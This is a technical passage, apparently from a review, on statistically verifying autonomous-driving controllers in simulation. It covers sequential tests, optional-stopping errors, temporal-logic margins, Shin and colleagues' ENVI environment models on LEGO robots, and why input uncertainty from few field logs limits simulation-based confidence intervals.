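*SMC-ES* (2026), a method for generating control policies, relies on the same kind of guarantee. If its sampling procedure ends without finding a counterexample, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

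The number of clean runs needed grows in proportion to the safety level being verified. Verifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes about three million clean runs, which may be too many even for a simulator.

### A test that decides when to stop

Often the engineer only needs to decide whether a claim such as "at least 95% of runs meet the requirement" is true, not estimate the percentage. No finite number of runs can reliably separate 95.001% from 94.999%, so the engineer first sets an *indifference region* around the threshold, where either answer is acceptable. If the region runs from 94% to 96%, the test has to be reliable only when p_sim is at most 94% or at least 96%.

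With both error rates at 5%, a test with N fixed in advance needs about 1,300 runs. The *sequential probability ratio test*, from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, usually needs fewer because it updates a score after every run. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the results so far would be at a 96% pass rate than at 94%:

- A pass adds ln(0.96/0.94) ≈ 0.0211.
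- A failure subtracts ln(0.06/0.04) ≈ 0.4055.
- At +ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ +2.944, the test stops and accepts "at least 96%".
- At −2.944, it stops and accepts "at most 94%".

The test accepts after 140 passes in a row, since 2.944/0.0211 ≈ 139.9. Each failure adds about 19 to the number of passes needed, so with one failure the engineer needs 160 passes. If the first eight runs all fail, the test stops and rejects.

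The average length depends on how clear-cut the case is, as these figures from Wald's approximations show.

| True pass rate | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 175 |
| 96% | about 660 |
| 95% | about 1,000 |
| 94% | about 580 |
| 90% | about 140 |

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average than the sequential probability ratio test when the true pass rate is one of the two values being compared. This guarantee does not extend to the indifference region between those values, where individual tests can run very long. At a true pass rate of 95%, the test is about equally likely to reach either verdict.

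The two stopping levels are approximations, but Legay and Delahaye explain that the sum of the two actual error rates never exceeds the sum of the intended ones. In their example, the intended rates were 20% and 10%, and 10,000 repetitions of the test gave rates of about 17.5% and 8.2%.

When simulations run in parallel, failures can arrive before passes that started at the same time, because a run that leaves the lane may end early. Entering results into the score as they finish would therefore bias the test towards rejection, so the engineer should enter them in the order in which the runs started.

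### Stopping when the result looks good

Wald's test permits checking the results after every run because its stopping levels account for the repeated checks. A fixed-N interval's 95% confidence level holds only for a single check, made after a number of runs chosen beforehand.

Suppose an engineer plans 2,995 runs to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, and one run fails. A plan that allowed one failure would have needed 4,742 runs, so the engineer makes another 1,747, sees no more failures and reports success. Either plan on its own would wrongly approve a controller with a 0.1% failure rate 5% of the time. Combining them raises that error rate to 7.6% because the controller gets two chances to pass. Another extension after a second failure would raise it again.

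More frequent looks at the results produce more false verdicts. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), simulated experimenters compared equally good systems and stopped as soon as an ordinary 95% interval favoured one of them. They declared a false winner in 16.38% of 10,000 trials, against 2.5% for a single planned look. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a 37.6% false-positive rate from 100 looks at a test with a nominal rate of 5%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) states that, with the common interval types, an engineer willing to continue indefinitely would be certain to reach an interval that excludes the true value.

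A stopping rule that ignores whether the result is favourable can have the same fault. Some tools recompute the Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues found that this procedure sometimes falls short of its stated confidence, even though each interval is valid on its own. The interval is narrower when p̂ is near 0 or 1, so the procedure tends to stop when p̂ is, by chance, too close to either extreme. With a target of five percentage points either way, for instance, it stops after 36 straight passes but would continue if one of those runs had failed. Kueffner and colleagues found a related error in the correctness proofs of most earlier work on a harder problem, checking systems whose individual transition probabilities are unknown.

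Because simulated runs take little compute, the easiest remedy is to choose a large N and look at the results once. If the engineer wants interim results, they can plan five looks in advance and compute a 99% confidence interval at each. All five intervals are then correct together with at least 95% confidence. At any given N, a Hoeffding interval is about 20% wider at 99% confidence than at 95%. Kueffner and colleagues recommend *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid together however many times the engineer looks. On average, their tool needed one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best. That figure applies to their harder problem, and a similar reduction should not be expected when estimating a single pass rate.

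### Keeping the margins

*Signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for requirements on measurements over time, can keep the margins that a pass-or-fail verdict discards. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, are a standard source for its *robustness* value, ρ, which is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it does not. For the requirement that the car always stays within 25 cm of the lane centre,

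ρ = min over t of (25 − |dₜ|) = 25 − max |dₜ|.

This is the margin from the earlier ten-run example, except that it is negative for a run that goes over the limit. In more complex requirements, "always" takes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. If a requirement combines different quantities, such as a margin of 5 cm on position and 0.5 seconds on timing, which one is smaller depends on how the engineer scales centimetres against seconds.

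Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, show why it helps to measure how far each run is from the threshold as well as the probability of meeting the requirement. They simulated a chemical system that settles at either a high or a low level, and required it to stabilise above 300 molecules. The estimated probability of meeting this requirement was 0.458. Runs that met it did so by 170 molecules on average, and the others missed it by 240. A system that hovered around 300 could have the same probability, but its margins would be small. For a driving controller, large margins on both sides would suggest two distinct kinds of run, while small margins would suggest that the controller needs slightly more margin, so the engineer would look for different faults.

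Margins can also describe the worst runs. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use two measures from finance. *Value at risk* is a quantile, such as the distance that 95% of runs stay within. *Conditional value at risk* is the average over the runs beyond that distance. In the ten invented runs from the start, the two worst peaks were 22 and 27 cm, so the average over the worst fifth is 24.5 cm. Lindemann and colleagues used such measures to choose among four neural-network lane-keeping controllers on a double left turn in CARLA.

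Estimating the whole distribution of margins takes no more runs than the Hoeffding bound requires for a single probability. The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality* puts a band around the entire distribution, with the same half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) adds the inequality to a model-checking tool to estimate quantiles and tail averages. With 738 runs, an engineer can estimate the pass rate for limits of 20, 25 and 30 cm, or any other limit, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within five percentage points of the true rate. That confidence level still holds if the engineer chooses the limit after seeing the data.

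The band is loose in the tails, however. If no car in the 738 runs went beyond 22 cm, the band still allows for up to 5% of runs doing so. The zero-failure formula lowers that bound to 0.4%, but only if the engineer set the 22 cm limit before the runs.

Margins can also make it possible to compare controllers with fewer runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test for comparing two robot controllers on graded scores, such as the share of a task completed. On data from over 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated trials, it needed up to 50% fewer trials than the best sequential tests that use only pass or fail. The data came from robot manipulation tasks, but margins can help in driving too, since two lane-keeping controllers that pass every run can be distinguished only by their margins.

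Finally, margins show how much a small model error could change p_sim. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves that a small disturbance can change a satisfaction probability substantially only if many runs are close to the boundary. If 3% of simulated runs have margins within 1 cm of zero, a change to the model that shifts every run's largest distance by less than 1 cm can move p_sim by at most three percentage points. If 30% of runs are that close, the same change could move it by up to 30 points.

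### Building long drives from short ones

The calculations so far apply to one controller, one requirement and one kind of drive. A real route combines straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts in many orders, and checking each combination separately repeats much of the simulation. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes simulating each road type once and calculating the results for the combinations.

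Multiplying the pass rates of the segments does not work, because a requirement can depend on what happened earlier. One of the paper's requirements forbids more than one near-stop in a drive. Suppose a drive has one straight segment and one intersection. With invented figures, the car makes no near-stop on 80% of straight segments, one on 15% and more on 5%, while the shares at intersections are 60%, 30% and 10%. Multiplying the separate pass rates of 95% and 90% gives 85.5%, which is too high because it counts drives with one near-stop in each segment as passes. If the segments are independent, the correct figure is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 81%.

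The method therefore tracks how far each drive has progressed towards a violation, in this example whether the car has had no near-stop, one, or more. It carries the share of drives at each stage into the next segment. The segments are not independent either, since the car's speed and heading at the end of a straight road affect what happens at the intersection. The method corrects for this by giving more weight to intersection runs that started in states typical of cars leaving the straight road, a technique called importance sampling. This works only if the recorded starting states overlap with the states in which cars arrive at the intersection. The method also assumes that the controller's action depends only on the current state.

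Pomalapally and colleagues tested a trained neural-network driver in the MetaDrive simulator on seven combined scenarios and four requirements, which gave 28 estimates. They simulated each road type 1,000 times and reused those runs across the combinations. For comparison, they simulated every combined scenario 1,000 times from start to finish. The table gives the absolute gaps between the two sets of estimates, in percentage points.

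| Requirement | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one near-stop | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Never slow for more than three steps in a row | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| At some point, drive fast, then slow, then fast | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| At some point, steer hard for three steps in a row | 5.3 | 11.6 |

The average gap over all 28 is 3.9 points. Sampling error alone can shift an estimate from 1,000 full runs by about three points, and the combined estimates also have sampling error, so many of the smaller gaps may be noise. The largest gap was for a straight road followed by a curve, an intersection and a roundabout in random order. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to poor overlap between the states in which one segment ended and the next began.

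The combined estimate may also tend to overstate safety. For the first two requirements, which are the safety rules, it was higher than the full simulation's estimate in nine of the ten cases where the segments came in a fixed order. These cases share many of the same runs, so they are not independent evidence, but an engineer would want to rule out such a tendency before relying on the method to approve a controller.

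With 15 minutes of simulation, the method collected 14.6 times as many runs as full simulation on average, because its segments are short and can be simulated in parallel. Its estimates differed from its own 1,000-run results by 2.9 points on average, compared with 3.9 for full simulation. These figures would not reveal any systematic bias in the combined estimates, because each method was compared with its own earlier results. When Pomalapally and colleagues divided the 15 minutes among the four road types, so that both methods had the same total computing time for a single scenario, the difference almost vanished (3.8 against 3.9). The method therefore saves computing time by reusing the same four sets of runs for all seven scenarios.

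## What the robot-vehicle experiments found about using few logs

Shin and colleagues tested ENVI on a small programmable LEGO robot that drove on printed paper. The border between a white area and a black area was the lane centre, and a floor-facing colour sensor reported the robot's position as a brightness value from 0 (darkest) to 100 (brightest). Such a robot can make hundreds of real runs, so the researchers could compare simulated and real results on a scale that would be very expensive with a full-size car.

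### Three seconds of driving

The lane-keeping controller in the 2022 study turned right by a fixed angle if the brightness was above 50, turned left by the same angle if it was below 50, and went straight if it was exactly 50. Shin and colleagues made five versions, with turning angles of 10°, 20°, 30°, 40° and 50°.

The researchers recorded 30 field logs per version, each one second long with 25 state-action pairs, and trained environment models on 3 to 30 of them. For the comparison, they made another 100 real runs of the version under test and 100 simulated runs. Each simulated run began with the first ten recorded pairs from one of those real runs. They repeated the experiment 30 times and reported averages.

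Eight measures described each drive. Two were the number and total duration of the periods that the robot spent close to the lane centre. The other six were the number, total size and total duration of its swings past an upper threshold, and the same for a lower one. After scaling every measure to run from 0 to 1, the researchers defined

accuracy = 1 − average over the eight measures of |real value − simulated value|.

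These results are for the 30° version, with models trained only on logs from that version. BCGAIL combines behaviour cloning with adversarial training and appears as BCxGAIL in the 2022 paper.

| Environment | 3 logs | 15 logs | 30 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCGAIL | 98.69% | 99.20% | 99.30% |
| GAIL | 96.15% | 97.62% | 97.83% |
| Behaviour cloning | 97.53% | 97.27% | 97.49% |
| Random (uses no logs) | 82.47% | | |

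Shin and colleagues concluded that very few logs, such as three, are enough for an accurate model, because accuracy rose only slightly with more logs.

### A compressed scale

The random environment in the last row changes the brightness reading arbitrarily, whatever the robot does. It is useless for verification but still scores 82%, so only the top 18 points of the scale separate a useless environment from a perfect one. The distance from 100% is therefore more informative than the score itself. For BCGAIL, this distance fell from 1.31 points with 3 logs to 0.70 with 30, so the extra logs removed nearly half of the error. For behaviour cloning, it stayed at about 2.5 points, which suggests that more logs of the same kind would not have helped.

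Averaging over eight measures can also hide a large error in one of them. A model that was 10.5 points off on one measure and perfect on the other seven would have an average gap of 1.31 points. The formula compares a single real value with a single simulated value for each measure, so a model could score well even if its results varied far too little between runs.

The shared openings also made the task easier. Each simulated drive copied its first 10 of 25 pairs, or 40% of the run, from the real drive. If the measures covered the whole run, they included this copied part, which may be one reason even the random environment scored so high.

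The experiments lack a comparison with the raw logs. An engineer with 30 real runs of a controller can average the eight measures over those runs without a model. Suppose runs vary on each measure with a standard deviation of 5% of its range (an invented figure). The average of 3 real logs would then score about 97.7% against 100 new runs, and the average of 30 logs about 99.2%. On these numbers, BCGAIL would be clearly better than the raw average with 3 logs and about equal to it with 30. The true figures depend on how much the robot's runs varied. Without this comparison, the accuracy scores do not show how much the environment model improved on the logs it learned from.

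### Models reused for new controller versions

Averaging old logs can't help with a controller that has never driven, so a reusable environment model would be much more useful for such a controller. Shin and colleagues tested this by training one model on logs of the 10°, 30° and 50° versions together. For the 30° version, the shared BCGAIL model scored 98.78% with 3 logs and 99.33% with 30, about the same as the model trained on that version alone. They then used the shared model to simulate the 20° and 40° versions, which had no logs in the training data.

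| New version | Environment | 3 logs | 15 logs | 30 logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | BCGAIL | 98.44% | 97.47% | 97.51% |
| 20° | GAIL | 97.03% | 98.94% | 99.21% |
| 20° | Behaviour cloning | 97.09% | 96.62% | 96.71% |
| 20° | Random | 79.63% | | |
| 40° | BCGAIL | 98.76% | 99.32% | 99.53% |
| 40° | GAIL | 96.85% | 98.18% | 98.73% |
| 40° | Behaviour cloning | 97.79% | 98.18% | 98.03% |
| 40° | Random | 81.60% | | |

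Every trained model was far better than the random environment, but BCGAIL got worse with more data for the 20° version. Its error rose from 1.56 points to 2.49, while GAIL's fell to 0.79, about a third of BCGAIL's. GAIL also gained more from extra data for the 10° version, climbing from 96.16% to 98.52% while BCGAIL stayed close to 97.5%. The 10° version was in the training data, so the novelty of the 20° version does not fully explain BCGAIL's results. The behaviour-cloning part of BCGAIL's training objective may be responsible, because behaviour cloning had the lowest score of the three methods for the 20° version with both 15 and 30 logs, but the study did not test that.

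This matters because the engineer has to choose a training method before seeing any results for the new version. BCGAIL was slightly ahead of GAIL on the three known versions with 30 logs (98.71% against 98.63%), but GAIL was ahead on the two new ones (98.97% against 98.52%).

The test was also fairly easy. Both new versions followed the same rule as the old ones, with a turning angle between two angles in the training data. The simulated runs started from real openings of the new version, which gave the model a sample of the new controller's behaviour. An engineer doing the same would need some short real drives with each new version, although 0.4 seconds per opening is much less driving than a full set of tests.

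Shin's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Environment Model Generation Using Imitation Learning*, went further with the same kind of robot. It covers lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to hold a set distance from the vehicle in front. Each system had five controller settings. Shin trained models on every selection of one to four settings and tested each model on the settings left out, giving 75 training-test combinations per system. The models from ENVI generally matched reality better than those from two ordinary regression methods. They were more accurate when the training data covered more settings and when the new setting was close to a known one. They were significantly less accurate when the new setting lay outside the range of the known ones.

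These three influences are hard to separate in this design. When a model is trained on one setting, a new setting can never fall between two known ones, but with four known settings it does in three cases out of five. The apparent benefit of covering more settings may therefore come partly from having known settings on both sides of the new one. The work extends the earlier results but does not replicate them independently, because the same researcher ran it with the same robots.

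### Two systems and 18 configurations

The 2024 study replaced the eight measures with two, one for safety and one for comfort. Shin and colleagues tested three versions of a lane-keeping controller and three of a cruise controller. Each lane-keeping run lasted about five seconds on a straight track. In each cruise run, the robot started one metre behind another robot and followed it along a three-metre track for about ten seconds, with a target gap of 200 mm.

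For lane keeping, the safety measure was the largest distance from the lane centre. For cruise control, it was how close the robot came to the one in front, relative to the 200 mm target. The comfort measure was the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

Each version made 50 real runs. The researchers used 20 for training, 20 for selecting the best saved model, and 10 for testing. They did this five times so that every run was used for testing once. They scored each model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and real joint distributions of safety and comfort. A score of zero means the two distributions are identical.

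The experiments tested 18 configurations, combining three training algorithms, two model types (deterministic and nondeterministic) and three selection measures. For both systems, the top three configurations used BCGAIL with a nondeterministic model and differed only in their selection measure. The table shows how strong the evidence was that each choice made any difference, using p-values. A p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the choice had no effect.

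| Choice | p-value, lane keeping | p-value, cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Deterministic or nondeterministic | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.47 |
| Selection measure | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.47 |

The training algorithm clearly mattered in both cases. The exact p-values are less reliable, because the test assumes independent scores. The scores here were related, since any two of the five repetitions drew on pools of 40 logs that had 30 in common.

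The researchers chose BCGAIL with a nondeterministic model and dynamic time warping as the best configuration for the rest of the study, based on its scores on the test runs. They used the same runs to compare it with other methods. Picking the best of 18 candidates and reporting its score on the same data tends to overstate its performance. The effect is probably small here, since several configurations were almost equally good, but a fresh set of runs would have removed the doubt.

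### Errors in millimetres

The experiments compared ENVI with a random environment, polynomial regression (which fits a curve to the data), and a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees). The two regression methods learned from the same amount of training data as ENVI.

| Environment | Lane-keeping safety error | Cruise-control safety error |
|---|---|---|
| ENVI | 1.19 mm | 10.49 mm |
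| Random forest | 1.66 mm | 18.77 mm |
| Polynomial regression | 2.37 mm | 28.34 mm |
| Random | 6.04 mm | 86.07 mm |

ENVI's error was 29% lower than the random forest's for lane keeping and 44% lower for cruise control. ENVI also had the smallest comfort errors, although the paper gives those for lane keeping to only one significant digit (0.00002 against 0.00003 for the random forest).

The error compares each simulated run with the real run that supplied its opening, and it appears to be an average absolute difference. Like the selection measures that compare a simulation with one held-out log, it favours models with too little randomness. If real runs from the same opening follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a perfect model has an average error of 1.13s, while a model that always returns the middle value has one of 0.80s. Shin and colleagues observed that the two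 regression methods gave mostly the same result in repeated tests. ENVI had smaller errors than these methods even though the measure favoured them, which makes its advantage more convincing.

The same arithmetic makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. If the robot's runs from a given opening varied with a standard deviation of about 1.05 mm, even a perfect environment model would show a lane-keeping error of 1.19 mm. Comparing pairs of real runs that started alike would have shown how much of the error to expect even from a perfect model.

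Shin and colleagues consider the cruise-control error of about 10 mm acceptably small, given the noise of the robot's distance sensor, but say they lack the domain knowledge to set an acceptable threshold. Whether 10 mm is small depends on the controller's margin. Suppose the requirement were a gap of at least 180 mm, and the real robot usually came no closer than 185 mm. A model that consistently made the gap 10 mm too small would turn most passes into failures. If the errors went equally in both directions, the average gap would be right but the simulated spread would be too wide. The average absolute error could be the same in both cases.

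### One training log against twenty

In the 2024 study, Shin and colleagues reduced the training logs from 20 to 1 and found that ENVI with a single log scored about as well as the regression methods with 20.

The paper is unclear about how many real runs ENVI needed. It says that the number of training logs varied while the test logs stayed the same, but it describes the results chart as showing the number of logs "for training and validation", and it uses "validation" to mean model selection. If the number of selection logs fell along with the number of training logs, ENVI needed two real runs. If all 20 selection logs were kept, it needed 21, because the engineer uses those logs to choose among 500 saved models. A regression method that produces a single model doesn't need selection logs, so in that case the fair comparison might be 21 logs for ENVI against 20 for regression, and ENVI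 would save no runs.

Shin's thesis reports the same error figures as the 2024 paper, so the experiments are evidently the same. According to the thesis, one environment model was trained on the logs of all three controller versions together, so "one log" probably means one log per version, or three in total.

The regression methods were also a modest benchmark. With 20 logs, their cruise-control errors were 19 and 28 mm on a target gap of 200 mm. If similar divergence scores imply similar errors, ENVI's error with one log was closer to those figures than to the 10 mm it reached with 20. The result shows that ENVI uses scarce data better than the regression methods do, but not that one log is enough to decide whether a vehicle meets its requirements.

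A single log also contains only one example of any condition that varies mainly from run to run. Shin lists two such conditions for this robot: the direction in which someone placed it by hand and the remaining battery charge.

### Ten real runs as the reference

The divergence scores use 10 real test runs for each version in each repetition. The plotted results show 50 simulated runs for ENVI, five from each of ten openings, and 10 for each regression method. It is hard to estimate the shape of a distribution of two quantities from ten points, and harder to estimate its extremes, where violations of a safety limit would be.

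With so few runs, even a perfect model would not average a score of zero. Suppose an engineer fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to each set of runs and computes the divergence between the two. If 10 real and 50 simulated runs came independently from the same distribution, the score would average about 0.5. With 10 simulated runs it would average about 0.8, so a method with fewer simulated runs would look worse even if it were equally good. Large differences between methods are still meaningful, because every method was compared with the same real runs and the study combined 15 scores for each configuration, but the scores cannot show how close the best model came to a perfect match.

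The researchers in both studies compared averages, distributions and individual margins, but did not check the kind of verdict that statistical model checking produces. That would have meant setting a limit, estimating the satisfaction probability from simulated runs and finding out whether its confidence interval contained the real value. The studies' real runs could have supported only a rough check. Even if all 50 real runs of a version met a requirement, the 95% confidence interval for p_real would extend down to 93%, or to 96% with the 100 test runs of 2022. Testing whether intervals contain the real value at the stated rate would require repeating the whole method many times, each time with new field logs.

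Shin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used a simplified robot and simplified controllers, and more complex systems could give different results. Their choice of driving measures could bias the assessment towards one aspect of driving. They took most of the training settings from earlier work on the algorithms without tuning them. Their logs contained sensor noise, but they did not study its effect systematically. In 2022 they added that a simple function that maps recent states and actions to the next state may not capture an environment that changes its structure during a test or responds to something other than the controller.

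The thesis describes a public dataset that could support a more direct test. It contains 6,250 real runs of a LEGO robot with lane keeping and cruise control working together, collected in about 100 hours of driving, with 50 runs for each of 125 combinations of steering setting, speed setting and speed of the vehicle in front. For each combination, a researcher could fit an environment model to five logs, compute an interval for the satisfaction probability and compare it with the pass rate in the other 45 runs. The 45 runs would estimate the real rate only to within about 15 percentage points in the worst case, but 125 combinations should be enough to show whether the intervals miss much more often than their stated error rate.

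## Why more simulated runs cannot replace missing field logs

An interval computed from simulated runs can miss the real satisfaction probability even when the engineer has chosen a suitable kind of environment model and made no statistical mistakes. The model's numbers come from a few field logs, and a different few logs would have given different numbers. The total error of the simulated pass rate, p̂, is

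p̂ − p_real = (p̂ − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real).

The sampling error, p̂ − p_sim, shrinks as the number of simulated runs, N, grows. The model error, p_sim − p_real, depends instead on the number of field logs, n, and on the form of the model. The width of the interval indicates the size of the sampling error, but the engineer cannot estimate the model error from the simulated runs.

### Five logs and 100,000 simulated runs

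Suppose that the largest distance from the lane centre in a real run follows a normal distribution with a mean of 30 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm. The limit is 50 mm, two standard deviations above the mean, so 2.3% of real runs fail. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the engineer knows the standard deviation and the shape of the distribution, and must estimate only the mean. In this example, the environment model only draws this largest distance for each simulated run.

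With five logs, the fitted mean has a standard error of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 mm. The table shows what the simulation would converge to if the fitted mean were one standard error too low or too high.

| Field logs | Fitted mean | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.5 or 34.5 mm | 0.7% or 6.0% |
| 50 | 28.6 or 31.4 mm | 1.6% or 3.2% |

About a third of all sets of logs would give a larger error than these. If the mean estimated from the five logs is 25.5 mm, 100,000 simulated runs would give a failure rate of 0.7%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.05 percentage points. The interval is correct for p_sim, but the real failure rate is about three times as high, far outside the interval.

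Extra runs can even make the reported interval less trustworthy. The next table shows how often a 95% interval from the simulated runs would contain the real failure rate if the engineer repeated the study many times with five new logs each time. The interval widths in the table are for a simulated failure rate near 2.3%.

| Simulated runs | Interval | Contains the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.9 points | About 30% of the time |
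| 10,000 | ±0.3 points | About 10% of the time |
| 100,000 | ±0.1 points | About 3% of the time |

The estimate hardly changes between the rows. Near the true mean, an error of 1 mm in the mean shifts the estimated failure rate by about 0.54 percentage points, so a standard error of 4.5 mm in the mean adds a standard error of about 2.4 points to the estimate. With about 40 simulated runs, the sampling error is the same size. Going from 40 runs to infinitely many would reduce the combined standard error only from 3.4 points to 2.4.

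An engineer with five logs is also as likely to underestimate the failure rate as to overestimate it, but the overestimates are larger on average. Half of all possible sets of five logs would give a simulated rate below the true 2.3%, yet the average across all sets would be 3.4%.

A real study would do worse than this, because the engineer would also have to estimate the standard deviation. With five logs, that estimate would be 7 mm or less about a quarter of the time. Even with the mean exactly right, an estimate of 7 mm gives a failure rate of 0.2%, and an estimate of 13 mm gives 6.2%.

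More logs would reduce all of these errors, but they would not correct a wrong choice of distribution. Suppose the real peaks followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, with the same mean and standard deviation. Then 3.0% of real runs would go beyond 50 mm, and 0.7% beyond 60 mm. As the engineer collected more logs, the estimates from a fitted normal distribution would approach 2.3% and 0.13% instead. The relative gap is much wider at 60 mm because few logs reach that far, so the estimate there depends mostly on the assumed shape.

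### Input uncertainty

Researchers who simulate queues, hospitals and factories call the error from fitting a model to limited data *input uncertainty*. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014), in *Advanced Tutorial*, split the variance of a simulated result into two terms. For a satisfaction probability, their formula becomes

Var(p̂) = Var(p_sim) + E[p_sim(1 − p_sim)]/N.

The variance and the expectation are taken over all the sets of n logs that the engineer might have collected. The last term goes to zero as N grows, but Var(p_sim) does not depend on N. When a model has only a few parameters, Var(p_sim) is roughly the variance of the fitted parameters multiplied by the square of the verdict's sensitivity to them, as in the conversion of 4.5 mm into 2.4 points above.

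Song and colleagues also describe γ, the ratio of the standard deviation from input uncertainty to the standard error from simulation. If γ is well below 1, more simulated runs will help. In the lane example, γ is about 51 with five logs and 100,000 runs, and it would still be about 16 with 50 logs.

The same problem affects comparisons between controllers. Wu and Zhou (2017) point out in *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* that an engineer with finite real data may fail to identify the best of several systems, even with an infinite simulation budget. For example, if the logs overstate the road's grip, a controller that steers too hard may win every simulated comparison.

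Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measured how often 95% intervals contain the true value when they leave out the error from fitting a model to limited data. They used a known probability, that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which is about 3 in 10 million. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew some data, fitted a mean and standard deviation, and estimated the probability from 10,000 simulated draws, using importance sampling to concentrate on the rare event.

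| Data points in the fit | Interval for simulation error only | Interval that includes input uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% |

The better intervals came from a bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data. With 100 data points, the average width of the bootstrap interval was 160 times that of the simulation-only interval, and about 46 times the probability being estimated. A hundred observations near the centre of a distribution give very little information about an event five standard deviations away. The bootstrap intervals' coverage stayed close to the stated 95% partly because Huang and colleagues fitted the correct type of distribution, which an engineer working on autonomous vehicles cannot be sure of doing.

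They then applied the method to a car that has to respond when another vehicle cuts in ahead. They fitted the starting gap and the time to collision to 12,304 recorded lane changes at about 30 m/s, far more data than a handful of test drives would provide. Even so, including input uncertainty made the upper limit for the crash probability about 1.5 times as high. Adding simulated runs narrowed the simulation-only interval but did not change the width due to input uncertainty.

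### Fifty runs that count as 17

All these calculations assume that the observations are independent, but driving data often aren't. The readings within one log share a road surface, a battery charge and a starting position. Simulated runs can have the same problem. For example, the plotted ENVI results from 2024 use 50 simulated runs per controller version from only ten recorded openings, and runs from the same opening are likely to resemble one another.

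A standard correction from survey statistics, the *design effect*, allows for this. If an engineer makes r runs from each starting state, and results from the same start have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (r − 1)ρ.

With five runs per start and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between runs from the same start, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if all the runs were independent. The 50 runs therefore give about as much information as 17 independent ones. A nominal 95% interval that treated all 50 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √3 and would contain the true value only about 74% of the time.

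More repeats from the same ten starts soon stop helping, as these effective numbers of independent runs show.

| Runs per start | Total runs | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 36 | 17 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 20 | 10 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The last column describes a deterministic environment model with a deterministic controller, where a thousand runs from ten starts contain only ten results.

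An engineer can avoid much of this by drawing a new start for every simulated run. But if those draws are based on ten recorded starts, they rely on a sample of only ten from the real distribution. Starts are easy to record, so an engineer could collect more by making many short real drives. This would improve how the model represents starts, but not how it represents the car's responses later in the run.

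The same correction shows that a long log may add little. If the model's one-step errors within a log have an average correlation of 0.2, the 450 training pairs from five logs of 100 readings count as about 24 independent pairs for estimating the average error. Recording each drive at twice the rate would double the number of pairs, but the effective number could not exceed 25 without more drives.

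### Refitting to resampled logs

Since the engineer cannot repeat the field tests many times, the bootstrap uses the existing logs to imitate the repetition. For an environment model, it works as follows:

1. Draw n logs at random from the n field logs, with replacement, so that some logs appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Fit a new environment model to this set from the beginning, including the choice among saved copies.
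3. Run the controller N times in the new model and record the satisfaction probability.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times, with B in the hundreds.
5. Sort the B probabilities and take the middle 95% as the interval.

The engineer has to resample whole logs. If they resampled individual training pairs, almost every refit would contain pairs from all the logs, and the results would vary too little. They also have to resample the training logs separately from the logs used to select a saved model. Otherwise copies of the same log could end up in both sets, and the selection step would favour a model that had memorised it.

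Suppose the five peaks in the lane example were 17, 22, 25, 29 and 35 mm, with a mean of 25.6 mm. One resample might contain 22, 25, 29, 35 and 35 mm, with a mean of 29.2 mm, which raises the simulated failure rate from 0.7% to 1.9%. Over many resamples, the middle 95% of failure rates would run from about 0.15% to 2.9%. This range includes the real failure rate of 2.3%, which was outside the simulation-only interval.

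The bootstrap becomes less reliable as the number of logs falls. Five logs allow only 126 different resamples, and three allow ten. With three logs, one in nine resamples, on average, consists of the same log three times. With one log, every resample is identical, so resampling adds no width to the interval. Resampling also can't produce a wet road if every drive was dry. Huang and colleagues compared bootstrap methods by estimating the mean of an exponential distribution from independent observations. The 95% intervals from plain resampling contained the true value 84.7% of the time with ten observations, 91.4% with 20 and 94.1% with 100. Intervals from five logs should fall further short of 95%.

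A *parametric* bootstrap draws new data from the fitted model instead of reusing the old data. For ENVI, the engineer would run the controller in the environment model to make n artificial logs, fit a second model to those logs, and repeat. Huang and colleagues found better coverage (92.2%) with ten observations, but attribute this partly to having assumed the right type of distribution. If the fitted model left out the variation in grip between days, the artificial logs would lack it too, and the interval would be too narrow.

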